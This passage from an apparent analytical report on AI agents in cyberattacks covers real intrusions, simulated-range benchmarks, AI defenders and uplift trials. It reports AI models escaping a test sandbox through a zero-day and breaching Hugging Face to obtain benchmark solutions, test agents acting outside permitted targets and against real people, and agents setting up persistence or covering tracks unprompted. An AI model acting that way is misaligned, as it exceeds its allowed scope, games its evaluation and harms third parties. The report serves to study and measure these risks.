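Sysdig sells tools for detecting such attacks, so it benefits from the attention it gets for reporting a "first". It also has not named the victim, so others would find it hard to confirm the damage. Its detailed timeline is still better evidence than a bare claim that AI was involved, because other specialists can examine and dispute the reasoning.

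### Why paying might not have helped

Ransomware victims pay mainly to get the key that unlocks their data. JadePuffer's agent generated a random key and displayed it once, but never saved it or sent it. Sysdig concludes that the victim could not recover the encrypted settings even by paying.

That conclusion may be slightly too strong. An agent normally receives the output of its commands, so the key might survive in the operator's session records. But the victim could not be sure that the operator had kept those records or would know to look in them. A key would also not recover the databases that the agent had deleted, unless the supposed backup existed.

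It is also unclear who would have received the money. The bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's technical documentation and appears many times in language models' training data, so the model may have reproduced it from memory. Clark also considers the possibility that the operator controlled the address and gave it to the agent.

The address has received about 46 bitcoin and has 737 transactions on record, and its holder moves every deposit on immediately. The holder could be a busy extortionist, or a stranger who collects money that other people send to the example address by mistake. Walton counts the lack of a bitcoin address among the signs of an unskilled operator, apparently treating the one in the note as worthless, while Sysdig leaves the question open.

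These mistakes made the attack worse for the victim and less profitable for the attacker. Victims pay a ransom only if they believe they will get their data back, and they will soon stop believing that of an operator who cannot supply a key. Sysdig considers JadePuffer financially motivated, and the ransom note suggests the same. But somebody trying out an agent, with no serious plan to collect a ransom, would have left much the same evidence.

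As of July, Clark had seen no operations against other victims but expected more attacks of this kind because they cost little to run. Sysdig has since published a second report, in which JadePuffer uses ransomware built to destroy AI models.

### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

In the second quarter of 2026, Google's Mandiant unit, which investigates breaches for clients, found that an attacker had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and used them as a base for stealing credentials from third parties. According to ITPro, the attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in less than six hours with an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of agent instructions. The campaign compromised thousands of credentials.

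The agents managed the scanning and fixed problems without an operator. The traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's network addresses. An organisation whose credentials were stolen this way might have blamed the first victim or noticed nothing.

Google knows more about the AI's role in this case than Sysdig could learn about its role in the JadePuffer case. This is probably because the attacker assembled the framework inside the victim's cloud, where investigators could find the agents' instructions along with the damage. Artex, by contrast, runs on the attacker's own server. SiliconANGLE also describes suspected activity by a Chinese-linked espionage group that ran open-weight models inside the cloud systems it had compromised. No AI company can monitor a model run this way, so the victim may be the only one outside the group with a record of its use.

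The six hours apparently do not include the original break-in. The attacker also arrived with ready-made playbooks for the agents, and nobody has published how long those took to write. The most impressive part is how quickly the attacker built a working system, since an ordinary scanner, once built, can collect thousands of exposed credentials in an afternoon. The six hours suggest that AI provided some uplift, but measuring it would require an estimate of how long a skilled programmer would have needed to build the same system without AI.

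John Hultquist of Google called the theft a "mass exploitation campaign", but the published accounts do not give the number of organisations affected or of credentials that worked. Google said in the same September report that it had seen no fully autonomous attacks on real targets. It evidently did not count this theft as one, perhaps because a person had broken in first and supplied the playbooks.

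The attacker's identity is also unclear. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* attributes the theft to TeamPCP, a criminal group known for planting malicious code in open-source software. SiliconANGLE and ITPro, which cover the same Google report, attribute the theft to an unnamed criminal and discuss TeamPCP separately, so SecurityWeek may have merged two cases.

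*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google thinks such frameworks currently "trade stealth for velocity". But investigators may be missing the stealthier agents, so the known cases may make agents look easier to detect than they are.

### AI in an attack that no agent ran

News reports often group agent-run attacks with other uses of AI in attacks, such as developing exploits. In May 2026, Google announced in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google's discovery may have prevented that.

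The AI's work in that case could have ended before any attack began. A finished exploit works the same way whoever wrote it, and a conventional program can send it to thousands of targets. By contrast, exploit_agent both wrote and launched exploits. AI's role is also less certain than SiliconANGLE's description, "the first confirmed case", implies, since Google wrote only that it *believes* AI developed the exploit. Google's records of Gemini's activity could not have confirmed this, because the attacker apparently used another model.

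PromptSpy, the Android malware from Google's May report, consults Gemini while it runs. It arguably meets the definition of an agent, since a model chooses actions and a program carries them out. But the model only chooses actions on a phone that the malware has already infected, which is a much smaller task than breaking into a company and moving through its network. PromptSpy also needs a connection to Gemini, so Google can interfere with it by cutting off access, which would not stop an AI-written exploit that an attacker already has.

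Other attacks exploit the victim's own AI tools. ITPro reports that TeamPCP, for example, tampered with the metadata of open-source software packages, which caused AI assistants to recommend malicious code to developers.

In attacks like this, criminals deceive the victims' AI rather than direct their own. Such attacks show that companies take on a new risk when they rely on AI tools, but they are not evidence that criminals can delegate an intrusion to an AI agent.

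### The Hugging Face breach

Signs that an agent carried out an intrusion do not show its operator's motive, or even whether anyone intended an attack. In July 2026, an agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It got in through a malicious dataset, gained wider permissions, collected credentials and spread through several groups of internal servers over a weekend.

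Hugging Face judged in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous agent framework had run the intrusion "end to end". The company did not know which model was involved and reported the case to law enforcement. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.

Unusually, outsiders can check what Hugging Face inferred from its own systems against an account from the agent's owner. Hugging Face was right that it was dealing with an agent. But it had suggested that the model was either a commercial one with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight one, and both guesses were wrong. One correct judgement does not show how often investigators mistake a script, or a person with a coding assistant, for an agent.

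Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agent took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed. This averages only two to four actions a minute, which is slow for software. The agent's persistence was therefore more revealing than its speed, because it kept replacing failed approaches with new ones for days.

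OpenAI had been testing the models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models find and exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, it had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking requests and left other safeguards off. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a zero-day flaw in software in the environment and used it to get out. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke in to obtain them.

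The operator in this case was OpenAI, which was testing its own models. It had set a hacking task, but said the models attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of a "rather narrow testing goal". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

OpenAI's later technical report, summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), found that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and broken into some of OpenAI's own systems. A criminal who wanted to sell that access would have needed to do much the same things.

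Some of the agent's behaviour looked cautious. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, noted that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the cloud service, it requested only a simulation. JadePuffer's agent, by contrast, deleted real databases. But restraint is weak evidence of an innocent purpose, because a spy who wants to stay hidden also has good reason to avoid damage.

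OpenAI had access to its own records but failed to recognise what was happening in time. Its monitoring raised an alarm on 27 June about agents moving through its network, but staff decided that the test did not need to stop. After its internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials. According to Willison, OpenAI then learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

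Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the intrusion, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. This delayed the investigation, though the same safeguards may have kept some attackers from using Anthropic's strongest models. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own computers.

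The breach still raised legal questions despite the lack of a criminal motive. The Record could not establish whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, and in August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the breach. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during tests before release. An organisation that correctly identifies an agent in its logs may therefore have been hacked by a model being tested, and may not find out unless the company responsible comes forward.

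## Tests of AI agents in simulated networks

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Such tests let researchers repeat an attempt and change one condition at a time, which they cannot do with a real intrusion. The design of the test determines how much realism they give up.

### What counts as success

The simplest test gives the agent one flawed program or server to exploit, often to read a hidden piece of text called a flag. Success is easy to check, because an agent that wrongly believes it has broken in cannot produce the flag. But the agent knows from the start that there is a flaw to find, and the test ends once it breaks in, when a real attacker would have to decide what to do next.

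Puzzles also become less useful for comparing models once most of them score near the maximum. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) cites solve rates that rose from 6% to over 75% within twenty months. The research group Epoch AI found that scores near the maximum had made it hard to see how much better Anthropic's Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

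A perfect score can also be misleading. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) uses the benchmark ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn a given flaw into a complete exploit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Some of the older flaws may have been in the model's training data, and the newer flaws may also be harder.

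A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent has to chain many steps. Success usually means reaching a final objective, such as a protected file, though some researchers also give credit for partial progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 single challenges at least once, but averaged 59% on a test of whole attack workflows. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 27% on the same test.

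The gap between 20 out of 22 and 59% looks larger than it is, because counting puzzles solved "at least once" is generous. A model that solves a puzzle on one try in five has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent tries (1 − 0.8^8). This measure may be right for a criminal who can retry freely, but it is wrong if a failed attempt alerts the defenders.

The third design uses smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold funds and release them by fixed rules. Researchers copy the blockchain as it stood before a past theft and let an agent attack the copy. They can then measure how much money the agent would have stolen, without any real losses.

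In all of these designs, the score depends on how much computation the model uses. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 with different amounts of computation. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance rose "log-linearly" with computation, so each tenfold increase produced the same improvement. The researchers saw no plateau. An attacker can therefore get better results from the same model by using more computation, but each further improvement takes ten times as much as the last.

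### The gap between a first compromise and a sustained one

Experts usually build ranges by hand, so there are few. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang et al., 2026) automated the work. Its agents attacked known flaws one at a time to find out what each would give an intruder, then combined compatible flaws into attack chains across three machines. The researchers kept a range only if an agent with full instructions could complete the chain. This produced 287 distinct attack chains, each set in networks of four sizes, for a total of 1,148 ranges. The number of really different problems is therefore closer to 287.

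Four models then made one attempt at each range without those instructions, with a limit of one hour and 300 turns. With the most hints, the researchers told the agent which services and known flaws lay along the route and gave it any credentials it needed. With the fewest, the agent had only an entry address and a goal.

| Model | Reached first machine, most hints | Reached all three, most hints | Reached all three, fewest hints |
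|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 15.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 4.5% |

Even when agents received the most hints, between 24.5% and 47.0% of the runs that captured the first machine failed to complete the chain. Jiang and colleagues call this the "sustained-compromise gap". Counting footholds therefore overstates the number of completed intrusions, in real attacks as well as in tests.

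Kimi-K3 captured the first machine in 74% of runs. Of those runs, 87% captured the second machine, and 87% of those captured the third. Each later stage was easier than the first, but only about 56% of all runs captured all three machines because a run had to pass every stage. This comparison makes the later stages look somewhat easier than they are, because the runs that failed at the start probably included many of the hardest chains.

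The hints made a larger difference than the choice of model. A map of the network raised Kimi-K3's success rate only from 15.4% to 20.1%, but adding details of the flaws and credentials raised it to 55.7%. The agent's main difficulty was apparently identifying which weakness to use, rather than navigating the network. A criminal can get some of the information in the hints from an ordinary scanner, which detects many known flaws without AI. The hints may also have led the models to draw on public write-ups of the same flaws.

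The one-hour limit probably lowered the scores too. In the largest networks, with about 50 visible machines, the median run of the three stronger models took 57 to 64 minutes, so many runs must have ended because time ran out. GPT-5.6-Luna's median run, by contrast, lasted only 27 minutes. The researchers counted refusals and early stops as failures, so its low score may partly reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability.

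### The AI Security Institute's results in 2026

AISI's ranges are fewer but more elaborate. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. No model had completed either before April 2026. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives the results AISI had published by May, and the table adds results from 1 December for a harder range, Zero Energy.

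| Range | Model | Completed runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

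With only ten runs, the rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones could be luck. If the improvement was real, it may have been small at each step. Assuming the 32 steps are independent, a 30% chance of finishing requires about 96.3% reliability per step, including retries, and a 60% chance requires 98.4%. Cooling Tower has seven steps, and on the same assumption, three successes in ten correspond to only 84% reliability per step. Its steps were evidently harder, so the number of steps is a poor guide to overall difficulty.

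AISI also tracks models' "time horizon", the length of the tasks they can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, for 80% reliability and a fixed limit on how much text the model could process, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then had longer time horizons than this faster trend predicted.

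AISI intended Zero Energy to last, and spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to compromise. The models therefore had to find a route the designers had not planted, and they did so the first time AISI used the range.

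Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The headline's five hours refer to the fastest run, which cost about $50. AISI says the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its ranges before. Such behaviour is better evidence of skill than success along a planted route, where recognising a familiar weakness may be enough.

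The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate may be below 100%. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. Even a 78% rate would be a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, which failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caution that the older model might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompting.

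AISI misconfigured the test, giving the models more access to internal systems at the start than the designers intended. The models had no login credentials, but in effect they began as an intruder who already had a foothold. The test is therefore strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can spread through a network of this kind, but weak evidence that it can get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

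AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so the results show what the model can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from it. OpenAI released the model with tighter restrictions on hacking help and extra vetting for customers who want fewer restrictions. A criminal would have to bypass those restrictions or obtain a vetted customer's access.

### An attack on a cloud system

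Zero Energy has no cloud systems, although many companies rely on them and several attackers in earlier sections targeted them. Unit 42 tested a multi-agent system called Zealot in an isolated Google cloud environment. The researchers told it to take sensitive data from a database, without saying how. A supervising agent divided the work among specialist agents for networks, web applications and cloud permissions, and the system copied the data out.

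Unit 42 concludes that AI-driven cloud attacks have reached "functional maturity". That is a strong conclusion to draw from this experiment, because the researchers planted the flaws themselves and report no success rate over repeated runs. They also had to intervene several times when agents got stuck in loops or spent a long time examining a machine that a human could see was irrelevant. Zealot's AI therefore pursued goals but needed human supervision. However, it once secured a way back into a captured machine without being told to, much as Claude covered its tracks in the Mexican breach.

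The researchers found no new kinds of attack. The system exploited a combination of well-known configuration mistakes, each of which might look harmless alone, and fixing any one of them would have stopped the attack. Unit 42 belongs to a company that sells cloud security, but its advice to fix such mistakes costs little to follow.

### Adding AI defenders

Most ranges have no active defenders. Zero Energy, for example, had automated controls but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, most of them from the security company Alias Robotics, put AI defenders into several ranges and compared the same attacking agent's results with and without them. The defenders fixed weaknesses, watched for intrusions and responded during the attack.

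Without defenders, the attacker captured between 41% and 100% of its targets, depending on the simulated network. The researchers report that defenders reduced this to between 0% and 55%. In two simulated networks, one with six machines and one with 30, the best defensive arrangement cut the share of flags captured from 100% to zero. In a military intelligence exercise, the attacker went from taking all 16 machines to taking none. In a simulated business network, a defender running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did not stop the attacker, but the attacker took 45% fewer machines and needed about three times as long to advance.

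The range of 0 to 55% leaves out a test on the same business network with a smaller model, alias2-mini, as the defender. It detected the attacker ten times as fast as Opus 4.6 had, but it failed to replace stolen credentials and locked itself out. The attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

The successful defenders had some unusual advantages. In one arrangement, a single agent had full control of every machine and could change all their settings at once. The defenders also started work at the same time as the attacker, whereas a real intruder may have been inside for days before anyone looks. The simulated networks had no real users, so the tests understate the disruption that aggressive defence causes. A real company cannot close all the services that might be risky, because its staff and customers are using them.

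Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that such ranges will remain difficult as AI improves, because attacker and defender can use the same models. That is a good reason to build tests this way. However, access to the same models would protect real organisations only if they adopted AI for defence about as quickly as criminals adopted it for attack. A test in which both sides start with an agent cannot show whether they will.

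### Stealing from copies of blockchains

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark based on 541 real thefts from smart contracts between 2020 and 2026. In its theft test, agents attacked 200 of these contracts on copies of their blockchains. The researchers told each agent the flawed contract, the function containing the flaw and the type of flaw. An agent's score was its simulated profit as a share of what the original thief took, capped at 100%.

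The best system, OpenAI's coding agent Codex running GPT-5.5, averaged 43.7% and took $57.4 million in simulation. It cost $2.39 per case, or about $480 for all 200. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost only $0.37 per case and still averaged 36.6% and took $44.7 million.

These totals are a poor guide to what an agent could earn, because a few very large thefts dominate them. The median theft in the collection was $49,000, and the largest was $513 million. GPT-5.4's average score of 43.3% was almost the same as GPT-5.5's, but it took less than half as much money. The average score is therefore a steadier measure of ability than the dollar total.

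The larger problem is that all of these contracts had already been robbed, whereas a thief looking for a new target has to search through many sound contracts to find a flawed one, and pay for the whole search. Anthropic made this point about its own benchmark in December 2025, when ten models together exploited 207 of 405 contracts for a simulated $550.1 million. That total comes from a different set of contracts and combines the results of several models, with up to eight attempts per contract. The lower figure of $57.4 million in the newer benchmark therefore does not mean that agents have become worse.

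Anthropic also had agents look for flaws that nobody had reported. They found two, worth $3,694 in simulation. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, which left about $218. Later models are more capable, so the margin may be much larger now. But the gap between $218 and hundreds of millions suggests that much of the headline figure comes from telling the agent where to look.

Another difficulty is that the models may have seen the original thefts in training, because the thefts are public and many have published reconstructions. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) raise this objection to a similar test, the benchmark of 117 selected flaws described in OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026). Agents exploited up to 72.2% of a subset, but all the flaws had appeared in public audit contests before the models were released, so the models may have seen them in training. Peng and colleagues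 conclude that agents reliably catch well-known patterns and benefit greatly from human hints, but cannot replace human auditors.

Agents were also better at exploiting flaws than at repairing them. GPT-5.5 scored 23.4% on the repair task in CyberChainBench. Repair was the harder task because a fix had to block the theft without disrupting legitimate payments, while an exploit only had to work. Defenders face the same imbalance with real smart contracts, many of which cannot be changed once they are on the blockchain.

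### Removing attack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A company that publishes its model's weights cannot ban users or monitor what the model does. Moonshot, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models, therefore tried to make its model less skilled at hacking. It removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

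The removal undid 9.5 points of a 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth. But the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, which could matter a great deal in a long chain of steps. Most of the improvement survived, probably because hacking relies heavily on abilities that Moonshot wanted to keep, such as reading code, using tools and recovering from errors, which let a good programmer work out much of an attack without having read about it.

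Tests on ranges support this reading. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, covers three new ranges with stronger security measures than AISI's earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level, though neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Kimi's weights became public about five months later, in November. That gap is within the four to seven months that AISI had estimated in July. The removal may have lengthened the gap, but Kimi was no further behind the leading models than usual.

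Moonshot's method is harder to undo than training a model to refuse. People who download a model can strip out its refusals, but restoring missing knowledge requires suitable data and further training. A determined group could do that training or let the agent look up the missing information. The method probably hinders casual users more than organised criminals, and if it proves too weak, Moonshot cannot recall the model.

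Better open-weight models also make refusals less of an obstacle to attackers such as the Artex operator, who switched away from Claude. Such an attacker could use a model that no company supervises and get about the same performance as Mythos 5 on AISI's three new ranges.

### How well the tests predict real attacks

Ranges are easier than real networks. Usually nobody is watching for attacks, few or no real users create confusing activity, and the agent isn't penalized for being noisy, so one that needs thousands of attempts can score as well as one that needs ten. Noise matters more outside a range, as it did when Tracebit's decoys caught every run of Artex. AISI accepts that Zero Energy does not show whether a model could avoid detection or cause real damage. The range is also smaller than most company networks, which gives the agent less to search but fewer ways in, so size alone does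 not show which is harder.

An agent can also succeed in a test without getting as far as a criminal would need to. The Artex campaign that pursued 292 goals and earned no money might have scored fairly well on a benchmark that counted the flaws it found.

Other features of the tests make attackers look weaker than they are. A laboratory fixes the target and the budget, while a criminal can try many targets, abandon the difficult ones and help the agent when it gets stuck. AISI used to give its agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, but in August 2026 it disclosed that some agents had used it to act against real people outside the test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests and then tightened internet access. Zero Energy ran without internet access, which made the public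 safer but the test somewhat less like a real attack, and AISI describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

Models can also find weaknesses in systems that were not built as tests. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to search a staging copy of their own research platform for configuration mistakes, and found several real ones. But the staff owned the platform and wanted the models to succeed, so the exercise was very different from an intrusion against an owner's will.

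Because attempts cost so little, an agent could perform far worse on real networks than in AISI's range and still be worth running. If real networks were so much harder than Zero Energy that only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, at the same $168 per attempt, each success would cost about $17,000 in model use. The criminal in Anthropic's 2025 extortion case demanded at least $75,000 from each victim. This comparison does not predict profits, since many victims do not pay and failed attempts may cost more than successful ones.

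## Comparisons of attackers with and without AI

Even if an AI agent can complete an attack in a simulated network, a criminal might have managed the same attack without it. Researchers can measure the difference AI makes, called uplift, as the chance of success with AI minus the chance without it, for people with the same skill, time and ordinary tools. This requires a comparison group without AI, which real intrusions never provide.

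### Better attackers or cheaper attempts

AI may let attackers carry out attacks that were beyond their skill. It may also save time, let one person attack many targets at once, or lower the cost of each attempt. These gains need to be measured separately. In a hypothetical case where AI raises an attacker's success rate from 2% to 6% and cuts the cost of each attempt from $1,000 to $50, measuring only the success rate would miss the drop in cost.

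| What AI changes | Chance of success | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Only the chance of success | 6% | $1,000 | $16,667 |
| Only the cost | 2% | $50 | $2,500 |
| Both | 6% | $50 | $833 |

AI raises the attacker's success rate by only four percentage points, from 2% to 6%, but it cuts the cost per success by a factor of 60, because the success rate triples and each attempt costs a twentieth as much. A study that gives everyone the same task and counts who completes it would miss the lower cost per attempt, which is the larger factor. With $10,000, the attacker can afford 10 attempts without AI or 200 with it, and the expected number of successes rises from 0.2 to 12.

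Cheap attempts matter most to criminals who have no particular target. An attacker targeting one particular company cannot switch to others, so they benefit mainly from the higher chance of success.

### Novices with chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, an American research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three chains of challenges, each imitating a complete attack. Half of the participants could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

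On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant.

The trial is weak evidence that AI did not help, because its groups were small. If half of the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on a difference in completion rates between groups of that size can exceed 20 points in either direction. An 18-point gain is then compatible with both no uplift and a very large one.

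The difficulty of the tasks also hid some of the help AI gave. If nearly everyone in both groups fails, counting completed chains cannot show whether the people with AI got further. AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give beginners enough basic skill or motivation to keep going.

Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not significant either. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish, but slowly, they would have lowered the AI group's average speed, and the comparison would understate the gain.

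Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with safeguards on. A criminal using an open-weight model without refusals would not lose time on these follow-ups.

RAND soon gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the models available in April 2026 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). It solved each one in under an hour, and all of them together cost less than $20. The people in the trial had eight hours and mostly failed at the harder challenges.

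The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process hung. But the study tested agents rather than novices, and a real beginner would have had to install the software and notice when something was stuck. One model also saved time and money by building on what a different model had left behind on a target, and there were no active defenders.

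A new trial with agents would probably show a larger benefit for novices, since an agent leaves them much less to learn. Between RAND's studies, the models improved and an agent that could act replaced a chatbot that could only advise. The trial would also help separate the effects of these two changes.

### Experienced testers with an agent

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a Chinese trial that did give people an agent. The researchers recruited 40 people, paired them mainly by penetration-testing experience, and randomly chose one of each pair to work with AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a simulated network. The AI group used Claude Code running a DeepSeek Flash model, from the model family most common on the open Artex consoles.

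| Measure | With AI (20 people) | Without AI (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid findings per person, average | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Score, weighted by severity, average | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 | 3 |
| Attacked something out of bounds | 15 | 2 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both more findings and a higher score, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. All 40 participants broke into the internet-facing part of the network, so few can have been complete beginners. Fewer went on to reach the internal network, but AI raised the share who did from 15% to 65%. Because the groups were small, the rough 95% confidence interval for this 50-point increase is wide, from 24 to 76 percentage points.

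The people who reached the internal network found weaknesses on about eight machines or services each, whether or not they had AI. AI apparently helped more people get inside but did not help them get further once there. However, the comparison is biased against AI because the three people who got inside without it were probably among the best in their group.

Yu and colleagues also ran the same agent once without a human. It made 22 valid findings and scored 76, more than the average person in either group, but never reached the internal network. It kept working on one application that yielded many findings but no way further into the network. One participant's agent got stuck on the same application until the participant redirected it to another, from which the agent reached the internal network.

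The participants intervened 1,131 times in total, or about once every eight and a half minutes per participant. Some of these interventions decided the outcome. When one participant's agent reported that it had run out of options, the participant told it to keep looking, and the agent got inside. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped.

AI also made the testers harder to control. Those using it took 505 actions outside the permitted targets, compared with 8 in the other group. This is a serious problem for a lawful tester, but a criminal has no permitted targets to stay within. If anything, these actions lowered the AI group's results by using up time that a criminal would not have wasted.

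Reviewers rejected 25.5% of the findings submitted by the AI group and, based on the published totals, about 19% of those from the group without AI. AI therefore increased the number of rejected findings far more than the rejection rate. The AI cost about $7.50 per person.

This uplift is much clearer than the one in RAND's trial. In this trial, the agent could act for its users, the model rarely refused, and the participants knew enough to direct it. The measure was also more sensitive because it gave credit for each weakness found. But this trial covered only one network and one model, so the 50-point uplift is not a general estimate of how much AI helps attackers.

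### Why there are few trials

Researchers cannot recruit criminals or let volunteers attack real companies, so they must build test networks, pay people for a day's work and check the results by hand. This takes so long that the models they tested are old by the time they publish. RAND published its trial in May 2026, four months after the last session, and its own follow-up made the main finding out of date within another month.

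Comparison groups that normally work without AI are also becoming hard to find. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, nearly all of them in China, and 95% had used language models for it in the past year. The respondents volunteered, so AI enthusiasts may be overrepresented. But if most testers now rely on AI, an experiment that takes it away for a day partly measures how well they remember working without it.

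Much of the other research lacks a suitable comparison. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared people who used an AI assistant during a 24-hour contest with autonomous agents given the same puzzles, but not with unassisted people. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice with an agent framework for almost a year. This can describe how a beginner learns, but it cannot separate the effect of AI from that person's talent and practice.

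### Agents against professionals

Comparing an agent with a professional shows whether the agent could replace the professional, but it doesn't measure uplift, which is how much the agent improves what a person can do. An agent that does worse than an expert may still help a beginner a great deal.

Early comparisons used contests. Anthropic reported that in one 2025 contest, Claude kept pace with the fastest human team for about 17 minutes. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic setting. Ten professionals and several agents searched for weaknesses in a university's working computer science network with about 8,000 machines. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, built one of the agent frameworks, ARTEMIS.

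ARTEMIS ran in two versions, one with a mixture of models and one with only GPT-5. The table's cost per valid finding is a rough estimate based on ten hours' work at the study's hourly rates.

| Entrant | Place | Valid reports | Cost per hour | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1st | 13 of 13 | $60 | $46 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2nd | 9 of 11 | $59 | $66 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 7th | 6 of 11 | $18 | $30 |
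| Average professional | n/a | 6.9 of 7.1 | $60 | $87 |

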